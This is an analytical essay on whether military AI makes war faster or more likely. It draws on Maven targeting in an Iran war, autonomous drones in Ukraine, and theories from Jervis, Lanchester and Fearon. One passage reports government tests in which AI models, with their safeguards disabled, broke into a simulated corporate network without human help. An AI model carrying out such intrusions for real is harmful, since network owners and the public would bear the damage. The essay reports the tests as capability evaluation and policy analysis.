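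Staff relied on Maven. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, classified use rose by 89 per cent from one month to the next, and language models processed about 20 billion tokens (short pieces of text) in one day. The Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what this produced, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 13,000 strikes depended on Maven.

### The school in Minab

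On the first morning of the war, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. Early reports from Iranian officials put the death toll as high as 175. A local prosecutor lowered the official count to 156 in April, after investigators used DNA tests to identify many of the remains.

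The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been part of it. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that satellite images show a wall went up between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016. By the time of the strike, the site had a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. The school had also had its own website for years, The Business Standard reported in *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

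The first detailed explanation came on 11 March, when The New York Times (2026) reported the preliminary findings of a military investigation. Officers at Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the building as a military target. Officials described a common human error and thought new technology was an unlikely cause. In June, Bloomberg's sources added that an intelligence analyst had noticed the change years earlier but recorded it in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Шафирко (2026) relayed that account in *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране*, published on the Russian state news site Vesti.

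Later reporting attributed a larger role to AI. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises what people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg. They said military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility, and Maven then included it among the sites recommended for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted the recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm, whose team had lost staff, never assessed the site. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision, and Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack.

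The two accounts are consistent. The false label came from people and predated Maven, the software passed it on, and the officers who should have caught it did not. It is unclear whether a slower process would have saved the school. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had relied on outdated maps, and three Chinese citizens died. Military planners had wrongly assumed that the agency had checked the site, and AI played no part in the mistake. But Bloomberg's sources said that Maven cut work on target lists from hours in earlier conflicts to minutes, which leaves people fewer chances to notice signs of a school, such as a playground.

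An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. By late November the Pentagon had still not published its findings, so AI's exact role remains unsettled.

If AI lets a military strike more targets, it can increase the number of mistaken strikes even when the error rate stays the same. If one target record in a thousand contains an error that nobody catches, a campaign against 1,300 targets produces one or two mistaken strikes, and a campaign against 13,000 produces about thirteen. In a war with a nuclear power, or near a third country's embassy, any one of these strikes could cause inadvertent escalation. The error in Minab came after the war had begun, so it is not evidence that AI causes wars to start.

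### Did speed bring victory in Iran?

The campaign was a success if judged by what it destroyed. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. Cooper said that the United States achieved its military objectives in less than forty days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region.

But Iran did not give in. It fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases on the day of the attack, and within eight days it had a new supreme leader, Khamenei's son Mojtaba. *Timeline* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, records that Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, joined the war on 2 March and the Houthis of Yemen on 28 March. Iran also claimed control of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil passes.

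Iran and the United States agreed to a two-week ceasefire on 8 April and signed a memorandum of understanding in June. By early July they were exchanging fire again, when American forces struck Iran in retaliation for attacks on commercial ships, according to ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026). That month, with the war still going on, Cooper reportedly told the White House that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted".

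ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that talks had stalled by 23 November. The United States was blockading Iran's ports, Iran was still claiming attacks on shipping, and the two sides were exchanging strikes less intensely than in the spring. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that in early December Iran was still holding to its demands for ending the war. President Trump and Vice President Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's defeats in the November midterm elections.

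Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He argued that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that they do not address whether hitting those targets will achieve the government's goals. Commanders then focus on the number of strikes and lose sight of what the strikes are for.

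The fighting over the Strait of Hormuz supports his argument. The United States has to persuade shipowners and insurers that a voyage is safe if it wants to reopen the strait by force, but Iran needs only to hit an occasional tanker or lay some mines to keep them away. Destroying nine-tenths of Iran's weapons may therefore do little to solve the political problem. Faster targeting would help if Iran's remaining launchers were in the open, but it cannot make Iran accept terms that it considers worse than fighting.

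This is only one war, though, and nobody can know how slower strikes would have changed it. Faster strikes may have reduced Iran's missile fire and saved American crews. The gap between military and political success also predates AI. O'Connor finds it in Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. The war is strong evidence that speed is not enough for victory, but only weak evidence that speed doesn't help.

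### Did AI influence the decision to attack?

AI could have affected the decision to start the war in two ways. Leaders could have received advice from it, directly or through intelligence that software had sorted, or they could have attacked because they expected AI to bring a quick victory with few losses. There appears to be no public evidence of either. O'Connor, CSIS and Klare all describe AI's part in planning and carrying out strikes, not in the decision to go to war.

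The closest thing to evidence that confidence in AI influenced Trump's decision to attack Iran is the timing. In January 2026, just over a month before the attack, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised a new era of American dominance through an "AI-first" strategy. That shows confidence in the technology at the top of the Pentagon, but not that Trump acted on it. The United States and Israel had also attacked Iran in June 2025, so they were willing to do so before the strategy existed.

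For now, the war supports the claim that AI makes attacks faster, but it is little evidence of whether AI makes states readier to start them. Better evidence of that would be a record of a briefing in which AI changed the forecast of losses, or of the war's length, for a president who had been inclined to wait. Governments keep such records secret, so their absence is not strong evidence that AI played no part. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users by May 2025, and some of the intelligence that reached the president's advisers may well have passed through it.

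### Autonomy in Ukraine

Maven helps people choose targets. In Ukraine, both armies are experimenting with drones that choose their own targets, but for a different reason. They want drones that work without the radio link an operator normally uses for steering, because the enemy can jam or detect it. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a newspaper investigation, until recently the two sides used machine vision on a large scale only for the final approach, when the drone locked onto a target an operator had picked.

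In an attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, Russia appears to have used drones designed to pick their own targets near the end of the flight. Operators sent the small Molniya drones towards a petrol station, with software trained on images to recognise propane tanks. One drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) quotes a CSIS analyst who called it the first documented case of an autonomous Russian drone killing civilians.

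The evidence for autonomy is fairly good, although it comes mostly from one side in the war. Ukrainian investigators found no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting. The drones carried small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars, and one held unencrypted images of the terrain and code for recognising targets. Reporters saw the wreckage of two drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own. The newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

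Operators could not control or recall these drones after launch. Like the much older Harpy, they are autonomous weapon systems. Three days earlier, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) had already reported large numbers of AI-enabled Molniyas over the city and warned that conventional drone detectors might miss them. In Russian-annexed Crimea, Ukraine has been testing its own systems that select targets independently, according to its former defence minister. No deaths have been reported so far.

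This kind of autonomy does little to speed up an attack. The drone flies no faster, and the operator saves perhaps a few seconds at the end. The main advantage is that the drone can still reach its target when jamming would have stopped an ordinary one. The larger gain in speed on this front comes from the number of drones overhead, which often lets either army spot a vehicle and attack it within minutes.

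Even so, the front lines have moved slowly for years, and the quick strikes are probably part of the reason. Suppose Norland's armoured column needs thirty minutes to cross open ground to Sudland's trenches. If Sudland takes an hour to hit the column after spotting it, the column arrives untouched, but if Sudland takes five minutes, it can attack the column six times on the way. Norland's drones are just as quick, so Sudland cannot mass its own vehicles for a counterattack either. Both armies have to spread out and hide, as Biddle's theory would predict, and they often advance with a few soldiers on foot. These groups can take a tree line or a few houses, but they can rarely open a gap wide enough for an army to pass through. Drones cannot open one for them, because they can kill a village's defenders but cannot occupy the village.

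## Whether AI favours the attacker or the defender

Quick drone strikes in Ukraine have mostly helped whichever army is holding its ground, while quick targeting in Iran helped the side that attacked. Political scientists use the term offence-defence balance for how easy it is to attack and take something compared with defending and holding it. If AI tilts that balance towards attack in general, it gives states a reason to start more wars as well as a way to fight them faster.

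### Jervis and the security dilemma

The best-known version of this argument is in the political scientist Robert Jervis's 1978 article "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma". A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe. Norland, say, buys tanks because it fears Sudland. Sudland cannot tell what the tanks are for, so it buys tanks too. Norland is now less secure than before, although neither government wanted anything the other had.

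Jervis thought the severity of the dilemma depended on whether attack or defence is easier, and on whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. He suggested measuring the balance partly in money. If Sudland has to spend three dollars to offset each dollar that Norland spends on attacking forces, attack has the advantage. If fifty cents is enough, defence does. The two conditions combine into four situations:

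| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | Most dangerous: states can hardly protect themselves without threatening others | A dilemma remains, but states can often be secure at the same time |
| **Weapons look different** | Aggression can pay, but an aggressor's purchases give warning | Safest: states can buy protection that threatens nobody |

War is more likely when attack is easier, partly because ambitious governments are tempted by the prospect of conquest with smaller losses. Cautious governments also arm early, because a neighbour that turns hostile could overrun them before they have time to prepare, and this alarms their neighbours. When defence is easier, Norland can rely on minefields and trenches, and it loses less if it misjudges Sudland's intentions.

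Leaders act on their beliefs about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, so an overconfident briefing on AI could lead Norland to go to war even if the technology favoured defenders. Before 1914, Europe's general staffs were very confident in attack, although machine guns, barbed wire and quick-firing artillery had made defence much stronger.

### Are any weapons offensive by nature?

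Critics object that few weapons are useful only for attack or only for defence. Germany used tanks to invade France, but defenders also use them in the counterattacks that stop invasions. A fortress helps an army hold ground and frees troops to attack elsewhere. In October 1973 Egypt used anti-aircraft missiles, which seem clearly defensive, to protect its army while it crossed the Suez Canal and attacked Israeli positions. Delegates to the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in 1932 spent months trying to agree on which weapons were offensive, and they tended to argue that their own countries' weapons were not.

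Jervis knew about this problem and accepted that much depends on how and where an army uses a weapon. The political scientist Keir Lieber went further in *War and the Engineers* (2005). He examined railways, modern artillery and rifles, tanks and nuclear weapons, and concluded that whether technology favoured attack or defence had done little to determine when states went to war. Biddle's work on how armies use their weapons suggests the same.

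The objection is convincing against attempts to label a weapon as offensive or defensive, but less so against narrower questions, such as whether cheap drones make it harder for a particular army to cross a particular plain. AI also makes weapons harder to label, because a drone's purpose depends partly on software that outsiders cannot see and its owner can change overnight. AI therefore probably pushes states towards the top row of the table, whatever it does to the balance between attack and defence.

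### Quantity against quality

In the RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (January 2026) take the narrower approach and divide warfare into contests between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, central and local command, and cyber offence and cyber defence. They call their assessment preliminary. They wrote it to advise the US military on how to fight, so readers have to work out for themselves what each contest means for an aggressor.

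For decades the Pentagon has preferred a small number of excellent weapons, such as the F-35 fighter at roughly $80 million each. The report argues that AI undermines that preference, according to ScienceBlog's detailed account, *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*. An autonomous aircraft needs no ejection seat, life support or pilot training, and an air force can store it for years like a missile. The report estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. Cheap one-way drones can also now strike with an accuracy that once required a cruise missile.

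Their main illustration sets 300 superb autonomous fighters against 950 simpler ones. Each superb fighter is nine times as effective, yet the larger force wins. The result comes from equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. They assume that every aircraft can fire at any enemy aircraft, so each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting:

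- superb fighters lost per minute = *k* × number of simple fighters
- simple fighters lost per minute = 9*k* × number of superb fighters

Here *k* is the rate at which one simple fighter shoots down enemies. The two equations imply that the square of the number of simple fighters, minus nine times the square of the number of superb ones, stays constant throughout the battle, so the side with the larger term at the start wins. In this result, known as Lanchester's square law, numbers are squared because a bigger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, published by the US Army War College, says that doubling the number of soldiers made a force four times as deadly, while better weapons raised its power only in proportion.

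Lanchester also described a linear law, in which each side's losses depend on the two numbers multiplied together. It fits a series of duels, as when two armies meet in a narrow pass and most soldiers have to wait their turn. It also fits artillery that fires blindly into an area, because a bigger force gives the shells more to hit. The linear law reverses the result:

| | Square law | Linear law |
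|---|---|---|
| 300 superb fighters | 9 × 300² = 810,000 | 9 × 300 = 2,700 |
| 950 simple fighters | 950² = 902,500 | 950 |
| Winner | Simple fighters, with about 304 left | Superb fighters, with about 194 left |

ScienceBlog describes the ninefold advantage as nine kills for every loss, but it cannot mean that in the square law. Under the square law, the simple fighters win, losing 646 aircraft and destroying 300, or about two losses for each kill. If the superb fighters shot down nine opponents for each loss, they would win easily, as they do under the linear law.

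The choice of law also affects budgets. Under the square law, a little over three simple aircraft can offset one advanced aircraft's ninefold advantage, but under the linear law it takes more than nine. If a simple aircraft costs 4.7 times less, buying in bulk saves money under the square law but not under the linear law. This is only an illustration, because the cost ratio and the ninefold advantage come from different pairs of aircraft. The advantage is that of Germany's Me 262 jet over the American P-51D Mustang in 1945. Heitzenrater and colleagues suggest that this is about the most anyone could achieve against a capable opponent, but one comparison between a propeller aircraft and an early jet is thin evidence for such a limit.

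Real air battles probably fall somewhere between the two laws. Networks that share targeting data bring a battle closer to the square law, because more aircraft can then join in, while jamming and short-range sensors bring it closer to the linear law. The equations assume continuous fire, but a one-way drone can attack only once. Ships and aircraft that carry a few large missiles fire in bursts, so the side that shoots first can win a battle it would lose under Lanchester's equations.

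The square law applies equally to attackers and defenders, but attackers usually choose where to concentrate. Suppose Sudland owns the 950 simple fighters and has to spread them over five bases, with 190 at each, too far apart to help one another. Norland attacks the bases in turn with all 300 of its superb fighters. It destroys all of Sudland's aircraft and still has about 264 of its own. Cheap, numerous weapons therefore mainly benefit whichever state builds and organises them first, and an aggressor gains more if it catches the defender dispersed. In the ground fighting in Ukraine, cheap weapons have helped defenders more than attackers.

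### Hiding against finding

Better sensors and software ought to help an attacker, who has to find targets before hitting them. But Heitzenrater and colleagues doubt that finders will gain the advantage over hiders. They describe "fog of war machines", software that would manage deception across a whole force. It would direct decoys, produce false radio traffic and move troops while enemy satellites are out of view. It could also reveal some real units to make the rest of the picture harder for the enemy to believe.

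Part of their case is that combining reports from many sensors is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly as the problem grows. If three sensors each report ten objects, there are about 13 trillion ways to match the three lists. With twenty objects each, the number has 37 digits. They argue that no amount of computing power can guarantee an answer in time, and that even a superintelligent system could not analyse information it does not have.

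The mathematical argument is weaker than it sounds, because it concerns finding the best possible answer in the hardest cases. A commander needs only a good enough answer to the case at hand. Software can immediately rule out most of the 13 trillion combinations, because an object seen in the north cannot be the one seen in the south. Decoys therefore make the problem hard only if many believable objects are close together.

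Whether decoys succeed depends largely on cost. An attacker with 100 missiles that cannot tell 20 real missile launchers from 180 decoys can expect to hit 10 of the launchers. Software that recognises half the decoys raises that figure to about 18, but the defender can bring it back to 10 by adding another 180 decoys of the same quality. The defender stays ahead only if decoys are much cheaper than the missiles and software needed to defeat them.

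Edward Geist, one of the report's authors, made a similar case in a 2019 article for War on the Rocks, which described the belief that information technology inevitably helps finders as resting "more on wishful thinking than technical assessment". Recent experience in Ukraine and Iran is less encouraging for hiders, but many of the targets in Iran were buildings, and neither war has tested the kind of coordinated deception the report describes.

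If hiding becomes easier, defenders benefit once fighting has started, because they can stay still while attackers have to move, but an aggressor may benefit more beforehand. ScienceBlog mentions two deceptions from the Second World War, the phantom armies before D-Day and Operation Mincemeat, in which the British planted false papers on a corpse to draw attention away from Sicily. Both helped an invader surprise a defender. A state that could hide its preparations this well would have a better chance of the quick victory that makes war tempting. Hiding also affects whether nuclear forces would survive a first strike.

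### Central or local command

Heitzenrater and colleagues think armed forces will keep mission command, in which senior leaders set the goals and local units decide how to reach them. They don't expect one headquarters to use AI to run an entire war, or swarms of machines to decide everything for themselves, though both are possible in theory. They argue that commanders lack information more than brainpower, and that AI can make headquarters and local units cleverer without giving either what the other knows. For example, a platoon can see that a bridge has collapsed, while headquarters knows that another division needs the road on the far side.

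This depends on communications remaining slow, unreliable or open to jamming. If every soldier and drone could send everything to headquarters instantly, the case for central control would be stronger. Jamming on the scale seen in Ukraine makes such communication unlikely in a war between capable states.

Another US Army War College publication, *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, is also optimistic about local command. In its example, an officer named Shevchenko receives an AI suggestion that activity in a ravine may come from an artillery staging point. Shevchenko requests a strike through Ukraine's DELTA combat system, and the strike arrives while analysts at headquarters are still assessing the wider situation. That speed is a clear advantage in the middle of a war, but it could be dangerous during a tense border crisis, because the analysts might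 have found a reason not to fire.

Local command gives some protection against an enemy that hopes to win by destroying headquarters on the first day. Iran kept firing missiles after the opening strikes killed its supreme leader, which shows at least that killing a country's leader need not stop its forces. But attackers also need units that can exploit an opening without waiting for orders, as German tank commanders did in 1940. The advantage probably goes to whichever army trains and trusts its junior officers to act on their own.

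### Cyber offence against cyber defence

An intruder needs only one way into a network, while the defender has to close all of them. Heitzenrater and colleagues accept that this favours attackers today, but think AI could reverse the advantage by writing software with far fewer flaws.

Software would have to become much safer to keep intruders out of a large network. If a network runs 1,000 programs and each has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of containing a flaw that lets an intruder in, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. Halving each program's chance of having such a flaw only lowers the figure to about 92 per cent. Cutting it to a tenth lowers the figure to 39 per cent, and cutting it to a hundredth lowers it to 5 per cent. Defenders would also have to replace their old software, and some military and industrial systems run for decades. ScienceBlog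 also reports the concern that AI tools are themselves targets, and that an intruder who takes over the AI guarding a network may gain control of the whole network.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, have since shown how much AI can help an attacker. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models performed on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network. According to the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the designers had modelled likely threats, reviewed the network's security and left no deliberate way in. Both models broke in on every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the fastest of which took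 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

Three test conditions made the models' task easier. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them helping with cyber attacks, a setup error gave them a head start, and no security team was watching. The safeguards matter less for war than for crime, since a government could train a model without them. The lack of a security team matters much more. If defenders had a 10 per cent chance of noticing the intruder in any given hour, an attack as fast as the quickest run would have about a 57 per cent chance of going unnoticed. If the hourly chance were 30 per cent, that would fall to 15 per cent. The test does not show which hourly chance is more realistic, or whether the model could have adapted once defenders began to shut it out.

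These models can still fail against harder targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the more difficult "Elite" category.

Outside the laboratory, AI is speeding up both attack and defence. In early November the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Developers of Linux, which runs much of the world's computing, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. Three weeks later the agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. None of the attacks used new kinds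 of weakness, and the attackers could rely on cheap, capable open models, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). One factor considered in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a review of the research, is whether anyone can control access to advanced AI, but for now attackers do not seem to need the best models.

In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that attackers can also use AI more freely than defenders. This is probably partly because an attacker whose AI crashes a machine can try another one, while a hospital or an air defence unit cannot let software shut down its systems on a false alarm. The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).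 It told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

In the short run, AI probably helps cyber attackers, especially against organisations that are slow to fix known flaws. Over a longer period, it could help defenders that replace their software and learn to let AI respond to intrusions. But an aggressor planning a war needs more than access to the enemy's networks. Norland would have to shut down Sudland's radars when its aircraft crossed the border and keep them down long enough to help the attack, and a routine software update the night before could ruin the plan.

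Cyber tools also fit Jervis's most dangerous case unusually well. If Norland buys a large amount of computing power to search for flaws in software that both countries use, Sudland cannot tell whether Norland plans to repair its own networks or break into Sudland's, and Norland may not have decided yet.

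## Whether cheaper war means more war

Whatever AI does to the balance between attack and defence, it could also let governments send machines in place of soldiers, so that they lose fewer of their own people and perhaps save money. That would make fighting more appealing, but it might not lead to more wars. Governments usually fight over something they could have divided by agreement, and lower losses in war would also change the terms of that agreement.

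### Fearon's bargaining range

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked what stops states from reaching a settlement without fighting. War is expensive, so both sides would be better off if they agreed beforehand on the settlement they would eventually reach.

His example is a dispute over $100. The two sides can split the money, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with even odds. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each side, because an even chance of winning $100 is worth $50 and fighting costs $20. Any split that gives each side more than $30 is therefore better for both than fighting.

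The same reasoning applies to the mountain pass. Suppose the whole pass is worth 1 and Norland would win a war with probability *p*. War would cost Norland *a* and Sudland *b*. Norland can expect *p* − *a* from fighting, so it prefers any larger share of the pass to war. Sudland can expect 1 − *p* − *b*, so it prefers any settlement that gives Norland less than *p* + *b* to war. Both sides therefore prefer a settlement to war if Norland's share is between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. The width of this bargaining range is *a* + *b*, the total cost of the war.

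If *p* is 0.5 and war costs each side 0.2, both governments prefer any settlement between 0.3 and 0.7 to fighting. If machines halve both costs, the range narrows to between 0.4 and 0.6, which still contains many settlements. Some would remain even if war cost nothing, provided the governments disliked gambling, because they would rather be sure of half the pass than take an even chance of all or nothing.

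This assumes that the two sides can divide what they are arguing about. Fearon thinks they usually can, or that one side can compensate the other with money. The United States bought Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war. The war came anyway, so a possible bargain does not guarantee peace.

Cheaper war can cause crises even when both governments are fully informed. Suppose Norland already holds 0.35 of the pass. When war would cost it 0.2, it accepts any share above 0.3, so it makes no demands. When the cost falls to 0.1, its minimum rises to 0.4, and it threatens to attack unless Sudland gives up more. Sudland concedes a little and nobody fights, but the crisis would not otherwise have happened, and the number of wars depends partly on the number of crises.

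Costs in this model are relative to the stakes, so making the pass more valuable has the same effect as making weapons cheaper. AI could also raise the value of what states fight over. Jon Lindsay's *The More Dismal Science* (2024) suggests that Taiwan may become more important to the United States because the Taiwanese company TSMC is a key supplier of the chips that AI needs.

### When one side has to guess

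Fearon gives two main explanations for why rational governments still fail to settle. One is that a government may not trust its rival to keep a bargain once the balance of power shifts. The other is that each government has private information about its own forces and resolve, and can gain by misleading its rival about them.

Suppose Sudland can make one final offer, which Norland will either accept or answer with war. Norland has new targeting software. If the software works, Norland's chance of winning is 0.7, and if it doesn't, the chance is 0.5. Only Norland knows which. (In Fearon's own version, the uncertain government seizes territory and the informed one decides whether to resist, but the reasoning is the same.)

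Sudland has two sensible choices. It can offer 0.7 − *a*, which Norland will accept in either case. Or it can gamble on 0.5 − *a*, which Norland will accept only if the software doesn't work. The gamble saves Sudland 0.2 if Norland is weak. If Norland is strong, there is a war, and Sudland ends up worse off by *a* + *b* than if it had made the higher offer. Let *q* be the probability that Norland is strong. Sudland gambles when the expected saving is larger than the expected loss:

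0.2(1 − *q*) > *q*(*a* + *b*), which is the same as *q* < 0.2 / (0.2 + *a* + *b*)

Now let *q* be 0.4. If war costs each side 0.2, the threshold is 0.2 / 0.6, or about 0.33. Since *q* is above it, Sudland makes the safe offer and there is peace. If war costs each side 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.5. Since *q* is now below it, Sudland gambles, and there is a 40 per cent chance of war, although neither government wants the pass any more than before.

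Only the two sides' combined losses affect the threshold. If AI cuts Norland's losses by 0.1 but helps it inflict another 0.1 on Sudland, the risk of war stays the same, though Norland can demand a larger share. Lindsay expects AI both to protect the side that uses it and to help that side destroy enemy forces more efficiently. Protecting one side's soldiers therefore doesn't necessarily make war more likely, even in a model where lower combined losses do.

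Norland could try to prevent the war by announcing that its software works. But Sudland would learn nothing from the announcement, because Norland would say the same thing to get a better offer if the software didn't work. A demonstration would be more convincing, but it might also help Sudland find a defence.

Japan had a similar problem before it attacked Russia in 1904. According to Fearon, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff thought his country had a roughly 50 percent chance if it struck immediately. Japan had excellent intelligence on Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. Russia might have compromised over Korea and Manchuria if it had known this too, but Fearon considers it unthinkable that Japan would have revealed it.

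### Lower costs against better information

Better intelligence could restore peace. Suppose Sudland learns enough about the software to know that Norland's chance of winning is either 0.6 or 0.65. The gap between a weak and a strong Norland then shrinks from 0.2 to 0.05. With each side's costs of war still at 0.1, the threshold falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.2), or 0.2. The probability that Norland is strong is still 0.4, which is now above the threshold, so Sudland returns to the safe offer and avoids war.

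For any gap *g*, Sudland gambles when *q* is below *g* / (*g* + *a* + *b*). If the gap and the total cost, *a* + *b*, both fall by half, this threshold doesn't change. In this model, lower costs lead to more war only if they fall proportionately faster than uncertainty.

In a single crisis the change is abrupt, because Sudland either gambles or doesn't. The effect is more gradual over many crises. Suppose that *q* varies from one crisis to the next and is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and that Sudland always estimates it correctly. With a threshold of 0.5, Sudland gambles in half of the crises. Norland turns out to be strong in a quarter of those on average, so one crisis in eight ends in war. The same calculation gives these rates:

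| Cost of war to each side | Crises that end in war, gap of 0.2 | Crises that end in war, gap of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 12.5% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 22.2% | 5.6% |

The numbers are invented, so only the direction in which they change matters. Real governments can also make more than one offer, which gives them more chances to avoid a war.

It is unclear whether AI will reduce uncertainty as quickly as it reduces costs. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) describes the theory of "deterrence by detection", in which drones watch a rival's preparations and give the defender time to respond. AI that sorts satellite images should help in the same way. But many plans for military AI rely on stealth and surprise, and Lindsay points out that a government cannot reveal such weapons to a rival without helping it counter them. He expects more miscalculation if AI adds to military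 power without reducing uncertainty about it.

Fighting with machines could also leave both sides uncertain for longer once a war has begun, because it reveals little about how much either government would sacrifice. In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke (2019) contrasts such a war with a *Star Trek* episode in which two planets fight a simulated war by computer, and citizens counted as dead report to disintegration booths. Each planet learns how much suffering the other will accept, but nothing about the other's real weapons.

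Gartzke concludes that conflicts fought by machines will be more frequent because they cost less, and less decisive because they reveal less about the two sides. The prediction about decisiveness, even if correct, mainly concerns how long wars last rather than how often states start them.

### The casualty argument

Fearon's model treats each state as a single decision-maker that bears the losses from its own wars. In reality, leaders order wars in which mostly other people die. Fearon thought this mattered a great deal but left it out of his article. In a democracy, soldiers' deaths can also hurt the leader, who may lose support or an election. According to the casualty argument, autonomous weapons weaken this restraint.

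Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that when a powerful state invades a much weaker one with machines, fewer of the invader's soldiers die, so the war causes less anger at home. Between well-matched states, they expect more low-intensity clashes, any of which could grow into a larger war. They assume, optimistically, that autonomous weapons will kill no more civilians than soldiers would. Even under that assumption, they argue, better weapons make the problem worse, because a more capable machine can replace more soldiers.

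Total deaths could therefore rise even if each war kills fewer people. If machines cut the deaths in an average war by 60 per cent but the number of wars triples, total deaths rise by a fifth. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would require armed forces to keep a significant number of people on the battlefield, which means accepting some deaths now in the hope of preventing more later. That policy is hard to defend to a soldier's family, and it is a good one only if the machines would otherwise cause many more wars.

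There is good evidence that military deaths reduce support for a war. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, note that American support fell as casualties rose in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan. But American leaders had already started or entered all three wars, so the decline is better evidence that deaths make a war hard to continue than that the prospect of deaths stops leaders from starting one. Other research they review found that Americans will tolerate casualties if a war secures important interests.

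American officials seem to think the public is less tolerant of casualties than it is. A leader who fears voters' reaction could therefore be more willing to go to war with machines, even if voters would hardly care which weapon the military used. Each operation with few deaths may also make the public expect even fewer in the next, a view that Walsh and Schulzke attribute to two other scholars. A president who has fought several wars with machines might then face as much anger over ten dead soldiers as an earlier president faced over hundreds.

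Elections restrain authoritarian governments less, but these governments can still run short of soldiers. RAND's *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition* suggests that Moscow might see robots as a way to depend less on manpower, given the poor performance and low morale of its troops in Ukraine. Such a government would value robots more for helping it keep an army in the field than for their effect on public opinion.

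### Did drones make people readier to use force?

Drones provide the best available test of the casualty argument, because for more than twenty years they have let governments use force without risking a pilot. Most are remotely controlled rather than autonomous, but that matters little here, since voters have no pilot deaths to react to in either case.

In 2016 CNAS asked people about a territorial dispute in which any aircraft they sent had a 50 per cent chance of being shot down. Half read about drones and half about crewed aircraft. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* reports that almost 52 per cent of the Americans who read about drones approved of sending them. It says approval fell by 10 per cent for crewed aircraft, but this is probably a slip. CNAS calls the fall statistically significant, but a 10-point gap would not normally be significant with only 259 Americans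 in the sample, or about 130 in each group. CNAS also describes a 27-point gap on another question as "much smaller". A fall *to* 10 per cent would fit both remarks.

The other question was about shooting down an aircraft the rival had sent. Among the Americans, 72 per cent approved of doing so if it was a drone, and 45 per cent if it had a crew. CNAS also surveyed 656 people who knew more about security, nearly half of whom had served in the military, and 263 people in India. Both groups were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft, but the difference was smaller than among the American public.

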